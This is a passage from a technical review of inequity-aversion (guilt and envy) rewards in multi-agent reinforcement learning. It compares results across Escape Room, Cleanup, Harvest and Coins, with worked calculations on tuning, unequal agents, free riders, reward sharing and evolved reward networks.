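The simplest of their three games is Escape Room, from the 2020 study of agents that reward one another. At each step, every agent stays put, pulls a lever or goes to a door. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point. If enough agents pull in the same step, the door opens, every agent at the door earns 10 points and the episode ends. If the door never opens, the episode ends after five steps. With five agents, three must pull, so the best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Selfish learners never learn to pull, because pulling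 benefits only the other agents.

Agents with true rewards, α = 0 and β = 1 reached the full 17 points in all eight runs. Guilt alone can be enough to make an agent pull. Suppose two agents pull and the third agent needed to open the door doesn't. The third is then 1 point ahead of each of the two that pulled, so its guilt penalty is 1 × 2/4 = 0.5 per step. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.975, as in the earlier calculations, this adds up to about 2.3 points over a five-step episode, more than the 1 point it would lose by pulling.

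An agent at the door still gains from leaving. It earns 10 points, 11 more than each of the three agents at the lever, so its guilt penalty is 33/4 = 8.25 and its net reward is 1.75.

Envy would discourage agents from pulling the lever, because each agent at the lever ends up 11 points behind the two that leave. With α = 0.467, the average estimate for people, envy adds 2.6 points to what an agent loses by pulling, for a total of 3.6, so it would lose less by holding back. Tuning set α to zero for these agents, in line with Fehr and Schmidt's result that envy hinders cooperation when players can't punish.

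The outcome is the best one for the group but far from equal. In every episode of a run, the same two agents left and the same three pulled the lever. The smoothed rewards restart at zero in each episode, so the penalty doesn't reflect who pulled it the last time. Mohamed and colleagues added a record of earnings across episodes, which reduced the rewards of agents with a history of being ahead. The agents then shared the lever in all eight runs, but their total earnings fell to about 73% of the optimum. They had no way to agree on who should pull, so often too few or too many did.

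#### Cleanup

In Cleanup with five agents, the tuned guilt-averse group earned 964 points per episode, compared with 248 for selfish learners. Its poorest agent earned 96 points, while the poorest selfish learner earned 5. This is the best independent support for the 2018 finding that guilt helps in Cleanup, because a different team obtained it with a different algorithm, in runs that weren't used to choose the weights.

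The result depends on a narrow range of weights. As noted earlier, a strong guilt penalty stopped these agents from eating at all. The next table gives the tuned weights for the settings where Mohamed and colleagues report them. They don't list every pair they tried.

| Game | Agents | Rewards in the penalty | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room | 5 | True | 0 | 1 |
| Cleanup | 3 | True | 0 | 0.03 |
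| Cleanup | 7 | True | 0 | 0.03 |
| Cleanup | 7 | Estimated | 0.003 | 0.1 |

The best guilt weight is 33 times as large in Escape Room as in Cleanup with true rewards. The effective weight of guilt explains most of this difference. In Escape Room, the episode ends as soon as an agent leaves, so the agent is penalized for its lead only once. In Cleanup, an agent is penalized repeatedly for the same apple. The guilt weight selected there (β = 0.03) is just below the values at which eating stops being worthwhile for the leading agent (0.035 to 0.118, depending on λ).

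Neither weight would work in the other game. With a β of 0.03 in Escape Room, an agent would lose only 0.07 points by holding back, far less than by pulling. With a β of 1 in Cleanup, a leading agent would lose 22.5 points for each apple at λ = 0.975.

#### Harvest

In the Harvest retest, which used seven agents, inequity-averse agents with true rewards had an average collective return of −1,935, compared with 211 for selfish learners. The inequity-averse groups either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another.

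The average alone is misleading. Its 95% interval is ±4,576, the width that would result if seven of the eight groups ended near zero and one ended at about −15,500. A loss that large requires roughly 300 hits per episode. So probably the agents in most groups stopped eating, and one group that fired constantly produced most of the negative average.

This failure doesn't prove that every weight fails. With α = β = 0, the agents would be selfish learners and earn about 211, so a search that included very small weights should have found a setting no worse than that. The search in Harvest covered only 40 settings for all the methods together. Either it left out weights small enough to be harmless, or the results of the three tuning runs were misleading.

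### Estimating rewards from an agent's own experience

The study mainly aimed to remove the need to know other agents' rewards. Each agent trains an extra network to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next. It then applies this network to the other agents' observations and actions to estimate the reward it would have received in their place. This works when all agents earn rewards for the same events. If an agent only cleans, its network could become worse at predicting the reward for eating, so each agent keeps up to 2,048 of its own rewarded steps and continues to train the network on them.

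The smoothed rewards and penalties are the same as before, except that estimates replace the other agents' true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues also tested a version that looks ahead. It judges agent j by

eⱼ + wγV(oⱼ), with w = (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ)

where eⱼ is the smoothed reward, oⱼ is what agent j sees next, and V is the judging agent's own forecast of its future reward if it were in that position. The factor w puts past and future on the same scale, so that for an agent earning at a steady rate, both terms are about equal.

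In Cleanup with five agents, looking ahead roughly doubled the collective return of agents with estimated rewards, to 1,353. The agents shared the apples and the cleaning almost equally, and the poorest earned 252. Mohamed and colleagues explain that a cleaner no longer seems far behind, because it gets credit for the apples it will soon eat.

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.975, w is 0.29. Suppose an eater has a smoothed reward of 2 and a cleaner has 0. If the eater's position is worth 4 future points and the cleaner's is worth 10, their levels become 3.14 and 2.85, and the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.29. If both positions are worth 10, the gap stays at 2. The look-ahead reduces the eater's guilt only if the cleaner's position is worth more future points than the eater's. It is not obvious that this is true when the cleaner is at the river, far from the apples.

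Results with seven agents cast further doubt on the explanation. Agents with estimated rewards earned 1,069 without the look-ahead and 1,006 with it, while agents with true rewards earned only 345, so something other than the look-ahead must account for the advantage. Inaccurate estimates are an unlikely cause, since the correlation between estimated and true rewards in five-agent Cleanup was between 0.98 and 0.99. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their explanations directly.

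The look-ahead also fails when agents see only the 15 × 15 cells around them, as in the original games. These are the collective returns in Cleanup for agents without memory:

| Rewards in the penalty | Without look-ahead | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| True | 573 | 0 |
| Estimated | 111 | 0 |

When agents see the whole map, an agent judging another's position has seen the same map from its own position. With a small window, the other agent may see a part of the map that the judging agent has never learned to value from that position. Its forecast is then unreliable, and it reacts to gaps that don't exist. Agents given the true rewards failed in the same way, so the reward estimates can't be the cause. Agents with memory recovered only partly, to about 400.

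In Harvest, agents using estimated rewards with the look-ahead avoided the collapse, but with little benefit. The group earned 271, and its poorest agent earned almost nothing. A control group, whose agents ignored one another and had their own rewards rescaled, earned 302. The improvement over selfish learners in this game therefore does not show that a dislike of inequality helped.

Mohamed and colleagues also tried using the comparison between agents only to set how strongly each agent learns from its own and others' successes, without subtracting anything from its reward. Inequity-averse agents trained this way earned 590 in Cleanup and never opened the door in Escape Room. Being ahead no longer reduces their reward, so they have no reason to avoid it.

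### Larger groups

Group size had a large effect on inequity-averse agents with true rewards. The next table gives the collective return in Cleanup, with 95% intervals.

| Agents | Selfish learners | True rewards | Estimated rewards with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 373 ± 206 | 820 ± 37 | 664 ± 213 |
| 5 | 248 ± 198 | 964 ± 107 | 1,353 ± 93 |
| 7 | 313 ± 193 | 345 ± 296 | 1,006 ± 133 |

Agents with true rewards clearly outperformed selfish learners in groups of three and five, but not in groups of seven. In Escape Room with ten agents, their average return fell to 3.8 out of a possible 45, while agents with estimated rewards still reached the optimum in groups of twelve. In Harvest with nine agents, both kinds of inequity-averse group collapsed, as did nearly all groups with other social preferences.

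Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an agent in a larger group can fall behind more companions. This can't be the whole reason, because the formula divides the penalty by the number of companions. The tuned weights in Cleanup with true rewards also had α = 0, so those agents received no penalty for being behind.

In Escape Room, too, the incentive is nearly the same in a larger group. With ten agents, five must pull, and an agent that holds back while four others pull receives a guilt penalty of 4/9 (about 0.44) per step, compared with 0.5 in the group of five. The decline in larger groups is more likely to come from difficulty in learning. Each agent's penalty depends on the actions of more agents, which makes it harder for the agent to link the penalty to its own actions.

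### Taking the weight from human data

If the best weight varies this much between games, a designer might prefer to measure it in people. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried this with data from 40 people who chose between a safe payment and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. Sometimes the choice also determined a partner's payment, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Participants regularly rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

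Mehta and Shah defined guilt as the extra drop in happiness after a partner's bad outcome when the participant, not the partner, had made the choice. They estimated this effect at 1.118, with a standard error of 7.39 and a one-sided p-value of 0.44. The 95% interval runs from about −13 to 16, so neither the sign nor the size of the effect can be determined from the data.

They then trained two PPO agents on a similar lottery task. An agent that chose the lottery lost w times the amount by which its partner's payment fell short of the lottery's average. Unlike inequity aversion, this guilt penalty doesn't depend on the difference between the two agents' payments, so the agent that chose the lottery is penalized even if both get the same bad outcome.

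| Weight w | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.398 |
| 1.118 (from human data) | 0.459 |
| People | 0.484 |

Mehta and Shah conclude that the human estimate brings the agents closest to human behaviour. However, they trained each condition only once, so the small difference between w = 1 and w = 1.118 could be due to chance. The estimate is also measured in happiness points per bad outcome, but the agents multiply it by an amount of money. On a 10-point happiness scale, the same data would have given a weight of 0.11.

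The human rate is also very easy to match. People chose the safe option 48.4% of the time, so an agent that tossed a coin would have come closer to that rate than the calibrated agents did. The study leaves open whether human data can provide a useful weight, and it did not test such a weight in Cleanup, Harvest or any other game with a shared resource.

### Why the results differ

None of these retests reproduced the benefit of envy in Harvest, but none closely repeated the original experiment either. In the 2018 experiment, one envious agent among four selfish learners was enough to produce the benefit, whereas Mohamed and colleagues gave all seven agents the same preference. A selfish learner that has been fined can learn to avoid fines, but an envious agent also has a reason to fire back, so a group of only envious agents is more likely to end up in a lasting fight.

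The size of the fine makes this worse. One hit lowers the target's smoothed reward by 50, and with λ = 0.975 the effect takes about 110 steps to shrink to the value of one apple. Until then, the fine affects the comparison far more than the apples the agents eat. The 2020 comparison in Cleanup had no fines, so it can't show whether guilt-averse agents would have avoided them.

Part of the difference for guilt may come from the smoothing, since the strength of guilt at a given β depends on λ. Whether agents can see the smoothed rewards may also matter, but no study here varied only this.

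The algorithm and the rules also determine how well selfish learners do and how much room that leaves for improvement, so "better than selfish learners" is a different standard in each study. In two-agent Cleanup with A2C, one selfish learner always cleaned. With PPO and five agents, selfish groups earned 248 on average, with large differences between runs. In the SocialJax version, also with PPO, Guo and colleagues report a return of zero for selfish learners. Demir and colleagues retrained inequity-averse agents with another algorithm, deep Q-learning, but mainly to study unequal players.

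SocialJax's baselines include several other social rewards but not inequity aversion, so it doesn't settle the matter. It would suit a direct test, since training in it is at least 50 times faster than in Melting Pot. Researchers could vary α, β, λ and the group size separately, with enough runs to detect rare collapses. Three tuning runs are too few, because if one run in eight ends in constant firing, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of the three will.

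## Tests with unequal agents, limited information and selfish partners

In the 2018 experiments, all agents had the same abilities, earned the same reward for each apple and saw everyone's smoothed rewards. Guilt worked only when most or all of the group had it. Designers can rarely count on these conditions. For example, warehouse robots from two companies may do different jobs, keep their rewards private and learn only from their own company's profit.

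### When equality rewards defection

Fehr and Schmidt expected cooperation to be harder when some players benefit more than others. According to Demir and colleagues, experiments with people in unequal Prisoner's Dilemmas support this, although the results differ on who defects more. Several found that disadvantaged players did, while one by Lopez and colleagues found that players with high rewards were less likely to cooperate.

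Demir and colleagues call a dilemma asymmetric if at least one of the payoffs R, T, S and P differs between the players. In their example the payoffs are years in prison, and an earlier conviction adds five years to one prisoner's sentence whatever happens. Call that prisoner Bob:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **Ann defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

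Each player still saves a year by defecting. But Bob's shortest sentence is longer than Ann's longest, so he is behind in every cell. With α = β = 0.5, the 1999 formula turns the game into this one:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | −3.5, −8.5 | −4, −6 |
| **Ann defects** | −4, −12 | −4.5, −9.5 |

Ann now does better by cooperating, whatever Bob does, because cooperating reduces her lead, while Bob does better by defecting because that reduces his deficit. In the only equilibrium, Ann cooperates and Bob defects. The same happens for any β above 1/3, with or without envy.

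Demir and colleagues therefore place each player on their own scale. They subtract the player's worst payoff and divide by the distance between worst and best, which is three years for both:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 0.67, 0.67 | 0, 1 |
| **Ann defects** | 1, 0 | 0.33, 0.33 |

Players who make the same choice now have equal scores, and only someone who exploits a cooperator is ahead. Demir and colleagues specify in the published version that these scores affect only the penalties, and the original rewards don't change. If Bob cooperates, Ann can still save a year by defecting, but her score would then be 1 higher than his, so she would lose β. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if both players have a β above 1. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so unequal players face the same kind of Stag Hunt that guilt creates for equal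 ones.

Rescaling also requires larger weights. Without rescaling, two players with Ann's payoffs would need only a β above 1/3, because the gap between exploiter and victim would be 3 instead of 1.

### Unequal players in Coins and Harvest

Demir and colleagues trained deep Q-learning agents in two games, with ten runs per method, to see whether the same problem arises when agents learn. In Coins, a red and a blue agent share a grid that holds at most one coin at a time. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Cooperating means taking only coins of one's own colour. Their version of Harvest has ten agents and a beam that removes the agent it hits for 25 steps instead of fining it.

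| Game | Unequal rewards | Unequal abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | One agent earns 0.5 per coin, the other 1.5 | When one agent takes the other's coin, only its own colour appears for 25 steps |
| Harvest | Five agents earn 0.5 per apple, five earn 1.5 | Five agents have a wider beam |

In Coins with unequal rewards, the high earner loses 3 points each time the other agent takes one of its coins, and the low earner loses 1. Selfish learners took coins of both colours, and their returns fell to about zero. This is expected if both agents take equally many coins of each colour, because for every two coins it collects, the high earner gains 3 points and loses 3 when the other agent takes one of its coins, while the low earner gains 1 and loses 1.

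Inequity aversion produced some cooperation but worked poorly, especially with the high earner. The weights may explain why. With β = 0.1, λ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, a one-point lead gives an agent a total guilt penalty of 0.85 points as the lead fades. The next table applies this penalty to an agent that takes a coin while the two agents are level.

| Agent | Net gain from its own coin | Net gain from the other's coin |
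|---|---|---|
| Low earner | 0.08 | −2.47 |
| Either agent in the equal game | 0.15 | −1.54 |
| High earner | 0.23 | −0.62 |

Guilt discourages theft least in the high earner, because its thefts take only 1 point from its partner and so open a smaller gap.

In Harvest with equal players, inequity-averse agents (α = 3, β = 0.05) outperformed selfish ones, which they had not done in the retests with fines. This may be because the beam here imposed a time-out instead of a fine. A time-out takes no points from its target, so it can't create the 50-point gaps that give envious agents a reason to keep firing.

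Unequal rewards led the low earners to stop moving and leave the apples to the high earners. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the heavy penalty low earners receive for falling behind. Low earners can't close the gap by harvesting as many apples as the high earners, because each apple is worth a third as much to them.

The size of the penalty doesn't fully explain why the low earners stopped eating, because an envious agent that is behind still gains by eating. A low earner that is behind only the five high earners gains about 7.6 points from each apple it eats, nearly all from reduced envy. But it loses about 4.2 points for each apple that a high earner eats. If all five eat as often as it does, it loses 21 points for every 7.6 it gains. Most of these losses come from events outside the 11 × 11 cells it can see. The low earners probably failed to detect the benefit of eating among much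 larger losses that they couldn't control.

The high earners scored well on sustainability, but this is poor evidence of restraint, because an orchard recovers more easily when half of its harvesters stand still.

Unequal abilities did less damage. When half the agents in Harvest had a wider beam, inequity aversion still produced higher returns and fewer time-outs than selfish learning, but it widened the difference between the two types of agent. Inequity aversion also improved on selfish learning in Coins, where the selfish agent with the special ability ended up poorer than its partner because its thefts filled the grid with coins of its own colour, which the partner could steal.

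### Three repairs in one package

Demir and colleagues changed the penalty in three ways. They first applied the rescaling from the prison example to smoothed rewards:

ê = (e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min)

Here e_min and e_max are the lowest and highest smoothed rewards the agent has had so far. A high earner at 3 in a range from 0 to 6 and a low earner at 1 in a range from 0 to 2 both score 0.5, so neither receives a penalty.

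Here the range comes from the agent's own history rather than from the payoff table, as it does in the prison example. An agent that others have always exploited may never have had a smoothed reward above 1. It would then get the top score for a reward that is very low by the other agents' standards, and the penalty would not reflect the exploitation.

They also multiplied each agent's α and β by a separate factor for that agent, so that agents with an advantage or more influence on the game would have a stronger social motive.

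| Type of agent | Factor in Coins | Factor in Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Low earner | 4 | 4 |
| High earner | 12 | 6 |
| Standard | 13.5 | 4 |
| Controls which coins appear | 8 | – |
| Wider beam | – | 6 |

The factors in Harvest follow this idea, but those in Coins only partly follow it. The agent that controls which coins appear has a smaller factor than its ordinary partner. The low earner's thefts do three times as much damage as the high earner's, yet the low earner's factor is a third as large. Demir and colleagues say they chose the factors according to the game and the degree of asymmetry. They give no rule for a new game and suggest that agents could learn the factors in future work.

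The last change limits what agents know about each other's scores. An agent learns the current score of every agent in its view. For an agent out of view, it copies the most recent estimate held by anyone it can see. If Ann sees Bob, and Bob last saw Cleo four steps ago, Ann copies Bob's estimate of Cleo's score. As printed, the procedure makes Ann do this even if she saw Cleo herself one step ago, so an older estimate can replace a newer one.

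With all three changes, both agents in Coins with unequal rewards learned to take only their own coins, and they learned this faster than with the plain penalty. In Harvest, the low earners went back to harvesting, and agents fired at one another less. The difference between agents with wide and narrow beams also disappeared. The changes had similar benefits for agents with a social value orientation, meaning a preferred ratio between their own and others' rewards.

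The experiments tested the three changes only together, so they can't show what each one achieved. The combined method also had an advantage in tuning, because it had a separate factor for each type of agent. Plain inequity aversion used one pair of weights for everyone, and the researchers had checked that pair in the games with equal agents. A smaller α for the low earners might have been enough to keep them moving.

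### Who has to know whose rewards

Versions of inequity aversion differ in what they require agents to know about one another:

| Version | Information used in the penalty | Does the policy see it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Everyone's true smoothed rewards | Yes |
| Mohamed and colleagues, true rewards | Everyone's true smoothed rewards | No |
| Mohamed and colleagues, estimated rewards | Everyone's observations and actions | No |
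| Demir and colleagues, repaired version | Scores of agents in view and copied estimates for the rest | No |

The last column matters once training is over. The penalty affects an agent only while it learns, so a trained policy needs others' rewards only if they are part of its input, as they are for the 2018 agents.

Demir and colleagues conclude that local estimates work as well as full knowledge, but their evidence is weak. In Coins, each agent sees the whole grid, so its information is always up to date. In Harvest, estimates can become outdated, though their average age soon fell to a low level during training. The repaired agents cooperated there with local information only. But the paper compares them with plain inequity-averse agents, which had full knowledge but lacked the other two changes. Testing the repaired agents with full knowledge would have shown how much performance they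 lost by using local estimates.

The repaired version also depends on honest reports. Each agent calculates its score from its own rewards and their past range, which no other agent can check. An agent that could choose what to report would gain by always claiming to be at the bottom of its range, because guilt-averse neighbours would then hold back and envious ones would have no reason to fire at it.

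The reward estimates of Mohamed and colleagues avoid this problem, because each agent judges the others by what it would have earned in their place. The researchers also tested the estimates with unequal agents, by making an apple worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Cleanup. With estimated rewards and the look-ahead, the poorest inequity-averse agent earned 224 points, compared with 117 when agents used true rewards. The researchers reused the settings from the equal game in both cases.

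The estimates are wrong here because an agent that earns 1 point per apple assumes that every agent does. The error may even help, since agents that eat the same number of apples seem to one another to earn the same reward. The rescaling by Demir and colleagues is meant to achieve this too, but here it requires no reports or hand-set factors. In the experiment, all five agents ate nearly the same number of apples and did nearly equal shares of the cleaning.

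Agents with true rewards could tell that some apples were worth more, but they didn't divide the apples accordingly either. The agents with more valuable apples still ate about as many as the rest and earned about twice as much. Mohamed and colleagues note that a stronger guilt penalty would be a better test, because tuning had selected a weak one.

### A guilt-averse agent among free riders

Suppose that one guilt-averse agent, with no envy, plays Cleanup with four selfish learners.

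1. The river starts out polluted and nobody can eat. All smoothed rewards are zero, so there is no guilt penalty.
2. The guilt-averse agent happens to clean. Apples grow in the field, and the other four eat them.
3. It is now behind everyone, so its guilt penalty is still zero. Its training reward is the same as a selfish learner's.
4. Cleaning earns it nothing, while walking to the field earns it apples. It can eat without any guilt until it overtakes someone.
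5. It learns to leave the river. Waste builds up, the apples stop growing, and all five agents are equal again, with nothing.

The guilt penalty thus has no effect when the others are exploiting the agent. In a mixed group, its effect weakens gradually as the number of free riders grows. The next table uses the earlier values (β = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.975) for a group of five in which a guilt-averse agent is behind every free rider and ahead of everyone else.

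| Free riders among the other four | Net gain from eating an apple | Gain when a randomly chosen companion eats one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.13 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 |

One free rider is enough to make eating worthwhile for the agent again, and each additional free rider makes producing apples for others less worthwhile.

Exploitation has the opposite effect on an envy-averse agent. Falling behind increases its penalty, which gives it more reason to act. It still has no reason to clean, but in Harvest it can give up some of its own reward to fine the agents that are ahead, and the whole group benefits if the orchard recovers. Selfish partners can therefore benefit from its policing without removing its motive to police.

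### Exploited agents and collapsing cooperation

"Guilt-averse agents are exploitable" can mean that they earn less than the partners who benefit from their work, or that they stop working and the group's cooperation collapses. The 2018 result supports the second claim, since guilt failed to sustain cooperation in groups with too many selfish members. It provides little evidence for or against the first, because the paper doesn't report what each type of agent earned.

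Exploitation can last without any collapse. Wei and colleagues trained ten inequity-averse pairs in the hard version of Cleanup, and most still had one cleaner and one free rider at the end. On a scale from 0 (one agent accounts for everything) to 1 (both agents are equal), the pairs averaged 0.60 for earnings but only 0.22 for cleaning. With only one partner, a cleaner can apparently collect enough apples to make the work worthwhile.

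Cooperation can also collapse when nobody intends to exploit anyone. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, analyses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players don't know how much their partner cares about them. For inequity-averse players, guilt removes the incentive to defect against a cooperator if β is above (T − R)/(T − S), which gives the 0.25 found earlier for the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. But a player with β = 0.5 and no envy (α = 0) should cooperate only if the partner is more than 50% likely to do so. With α = 0.5, that threshold rises to 75%, because envy makes being exploited worse.

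Most of Hashidate's paper concerns altruists, who value their partner's payoff for its own sake. It shows that they can settle on either cooperation or defection with the same payoffs and correct beliefs, if fear is a stronger motive for defecting than greed. A player with too little confidence in a belief may defect even if the belief is right. Learning agents have no explicit beliefs of this kind, but their policies depend on how often their partners cooperated during training, so a run of defections by partners could have a similar effect.

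Unfamiliar partners are a harder test for an agent than the ones it trained with. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports that ordinary learners often learn to free-ride on a training partner and then do badly with new ones. Making agents more cautious about what their partners might do reduced free-riding. The paper didn't test inequity aversion, but the pairs trained by Wei and colleagues would face the same problem. Of their 20 inequity-averse agents, 9 were free riders. If agents from different runs were paired and kept their habits, about 19% of the pairs would have no cleaner, compared with 10% of the pairs that trained together.

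*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) provides a standard way to run such tests. In one of its games, either one trained agent joins seven unfamiliar agents, or two unfamiliar visitors join six trained agents. The game also includes a scenario in which the visitors defect. Demir and colleagues built their games on the Melting Pot software, but they report results only for groups that trained together.

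Researchers have also used inequity aversion to describe how a language model responds when its opponent defects. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents each choose a quantity, and an agent's profit changes with its own quantity x₁ at the rate 15 − 2x₁ − x₂, where x₂ is the other agent's quantity. When the experimenters made the opponent defect by choosing 5.625, the model chose 5. When the opponent then cut its quantity to 2.5, the model returned to a cooperative 3.75. The paper explains this with an inequity-aversion weight that rises to 1 after the defection and returns to 0 after the cut. This is weak evidence for the motive, because the researchers calculated the weight from the choice it is meant to explain. Both agents would also choose 5 if each maximised its own profit.

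Agents in Cleanup and Harvest cannot leave a partner who exploits them. *Inequity aversion and the evolution of cooperation* (2014) models a population in which agents can. They dislike unequal payoffs and look for partners with whom they can share more equally. Cooperators therefore tend to find one another, and cooperation comes to dominate when it lowers an agent's own payoff only slightly. This happens more reliably if agents interact mainly with their neighbours. A dislike of inequality can protect cooperators from free riders without fines, but only if agents can choose their partners.

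## Whether success depends on the choice of test games

Most of the evidence for inequity aversion comes from two games, Cleanup and Harvest, and each penalty clearly helped in only one of them. A sceptic could say that the method works only when someone picks the right penalty for the game.

### The case against the 2018 results

Hughes and colleagues explained this pattern after seeing it, and could have explained the opposite pattern just as easily. If envy had worked in Cleanup, they could have said that free riders stand together in the apple field, where they are easy to fine. If guilt had worked in Harvest, they could have said that the game requires restraint, and that an agent that feels guilty about being ahead stops eating.

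The theory behind the penalty even gave reason to expect one of these other outcomes. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, envious players who can punish others at little loss to themselves make everyone contribute to a public good. Cleanup is a public goods dilemma where agents can punish at little loss to themselves, yet envy didn't help there.

Hughes and colleagues also picked the weights by how well they worked in the same games they then used to report success. Those games met the conditions the method needs, since agents saw one another's rewards, had the same abilities and could fine another agent fifty times the reward they gave up to do so. When Demir and colleagues made the rewards in Harvest unequal, the low earners stopped moving.

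One reviewer whose comments NIPS (2018) published made a similar complaint. The reviewer wasn't convinced that inequity aversion would help "beyond selected games in selected settings" and wrote that the results "seem cherry-picking to me". After the authors replied, the reviewer praised the new introduction, agreed that the method could apply to a wide range of problems, and adjusted the score accordingly. The updated comment mentions no new experiment, so the reviewer seems to have changed their mind about the idea's promise without seeing new evidence.

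The paper reports that envy failed in Cleanup and that guilt did little in Harvest, and its supplement calls the success "task-conditional", so the charge of cherry-picking is unfair if taken literally. But the paper also concludes that guilt suits public goods dilemmas and envy suits commons dilemmas, and one game of each kind is far too little evidence for that.

### Why not reward the group's total?

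Another reviewer recommended acceptance and liked that the paper offered a simple heuristic for a wide class of problems. This reviewer also asked what the research was for, and why not "just optimize joint rewards" when the designer controls all the agents, as in robot soccer.

Hughes and colleagues answer in their supplement that they are studying individual dispositions, a problem that a joint reward would assume away. Besides the practical objections about credit and privacy, they argue that a joint reward makes agents overfit to their companions' outcomes.

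The first answer is good for a study of individual motives, but two of the practical objections also apply to inequity aversion. An agent that sees everyone's smoothed rewards can add them up, so it already has the information that is supposed to be private. Its own training reward also depends on the other agents' rewards.

The objection about credit has better support. Guo and colleagues trained PPO agents in nine games and varied how much each companion's reward counted relative to the agent's own. Agents with a fully common reward earned more than selfish learners in all nine. In Cleanup, however, they earned much less than agents that shared only part of their reward:

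| Weight of each companion's reward (own reward = 1) | Collective return in Cleanup | Collective return in Harvest (open map) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 0 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 | 283 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 393 |
| 1 (common reward) | 970 | 420 |

Guo and colleagues think that keeping some individual incentive makes it easier for agents to learn which of their actions led to reward. The common reward did best in Harvest, so this credit assignment problem isn't equally serious in every game.

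*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* estimates the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while the group still cooperates fully. With seven agents, this share was about 29% in Harvest and 25% in Cleanup, with the rest divided equally among the other six. At 25%, the Harvest groups earned 510, not significantly less than their best result of 540. A single setting therefore worked in both games, although the agents had an easier start than those of 2018 because they had first practised alone and, in Cleanup, already knew how to clean.

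Sharing rewards is the obvious first choice for a designer who controls every agent and wants the largest total reward. Inequity aversion is still of interest if the designer also cares who gets the apples, because groups that share rewards can split into agents that eat many apples and agents that mostly clean and eat few.

### Letting evolution choose the reward

The supplement names a study with evolved rewards as a natural next step. Wang and colleagues carried it out, replacing the two penalties with a tiny neural network that turns the agents' smoothed rewards into an intrinsic reward:

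u = v₁ max(w₁·f + b₁, 0) + v₂ max(w₂·f + b₂, 0)

Here f lists the smoothed rewards of all five agents, with the agent's own first. Each w is a list of five weights, so the network has 14 adjustable numbers. It can compare an agent's reward with the average of the others' rewards, but it is too small to compare that reward with each of the others separately, as Fehr and Schmidt's formula does.

Agents learned their policies by reinforcement learning, while evolution slowly changed the reward networks. The system drew five agents from a population of 50 for each episode. It copied the more successful networks with small random changes and dropped the less successful ones.

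Wang and colleagues varied how they matched agents and how they judged the reward networks. They matched agents either randomly or assortatively, meaning cooperators with cooperators. For assortative matching in Cleanup, they ranked agents by how long each had cleaned in the last episode. In Harvest, they counted an agent as cooperative if it had earned less than the average.

In some experiments each agent had its own reward network, and evolution selected networks by what that agent earned. In others all five players shared a reward network, and evolution selected networks by what the whole group earned but still selected policies by individual earnings.

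| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| One per agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| One for the whole group | Random | As high as in 2018 | As high as in 2018 |

With random matching, an agent whose reward network leads it to clean earns less than the other players who eat the apples its cleaning allows to grow. Selection on individual earnings then removes that network. Assortative matching protects cleaners by grouping them with other cleaners. A shared reward network also protects them, since no player in the group can have a more selfish reward than the rest.

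The reviewer who asked about joint rewards also suggested studying how such dispositions evolve. These results suggest that the dispositions don't evolve on their own when agents meet at random and are selected for individual success. The shared network works only because someone measures the group's total and selects on it. A designer who can do that could also put the total directly into the agents' rewards.

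Wang and colleagues also tried feeding the network each agent's forecast of its future reward instead of its smoothed past reward. This generally performed worse and was less stable, probably because the forecasts are poor early in training.

The evolved weights differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights (v₁ and v₂) ended up close to zero. In Harvest, both were large and had opposite signs. Wang and colleagues interpret the Cleanup network as simply rewarding an agent when other agents are rewarded. They think Harvest needed something more complex, to keep other agents from overusing the apples.

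The network's weights suggest that inequity aversion did not evolve in Cleanup. Wang and colleagues describe the entries of w₁ and w₂ as arbitrary but positive. If only one half of the network matters and all its weights are positive, the intrinsic reward rises with everyone's recent earnings, including the agent's own, and doesn't respond to gaps between agents' earnings.

In Harvest, opposite signs allow a reward that rises and then falls. Suppose S is a weighted sum of everyone's recent rewards. A hypothetical reward of max(S, 0) − 2 max(S − 5, 0) grows as S rises from 0 to 5 and shrinks after that, so it would discourage the whole group from eating too fast. The real networks may work differently, because two sets of positive weights can also produce a comparison between agents.

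The study supports the view that rewards based on other agents' earnings can help in both games, and the shared network did so without anyone choosing a penalty by hand. Wang and colleagues didn't find a single weighting that suits both games, but they didn't rule one out. They evolved each network in one game and don't report moving any between Cleanup and Harvest. Testing the networks in the other game would be more informative than comparing their weights, since networks with different weights can compute nearly the same reward.

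### Traffic lights in two cities

An application to traffic lights comes closer to a test in a new setting. Hassanjani, Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Inequity aversion reduces travel time in the traffic light control problem*, added the two penalties to CoLight, a system in which each intersection is an agent that exchanges information with its neighbours. An agent's reward is higher when the queues at its intersection are shorter. The simulations used traffic data from 16 intersections in Hangzhou and 12 in Jinan.

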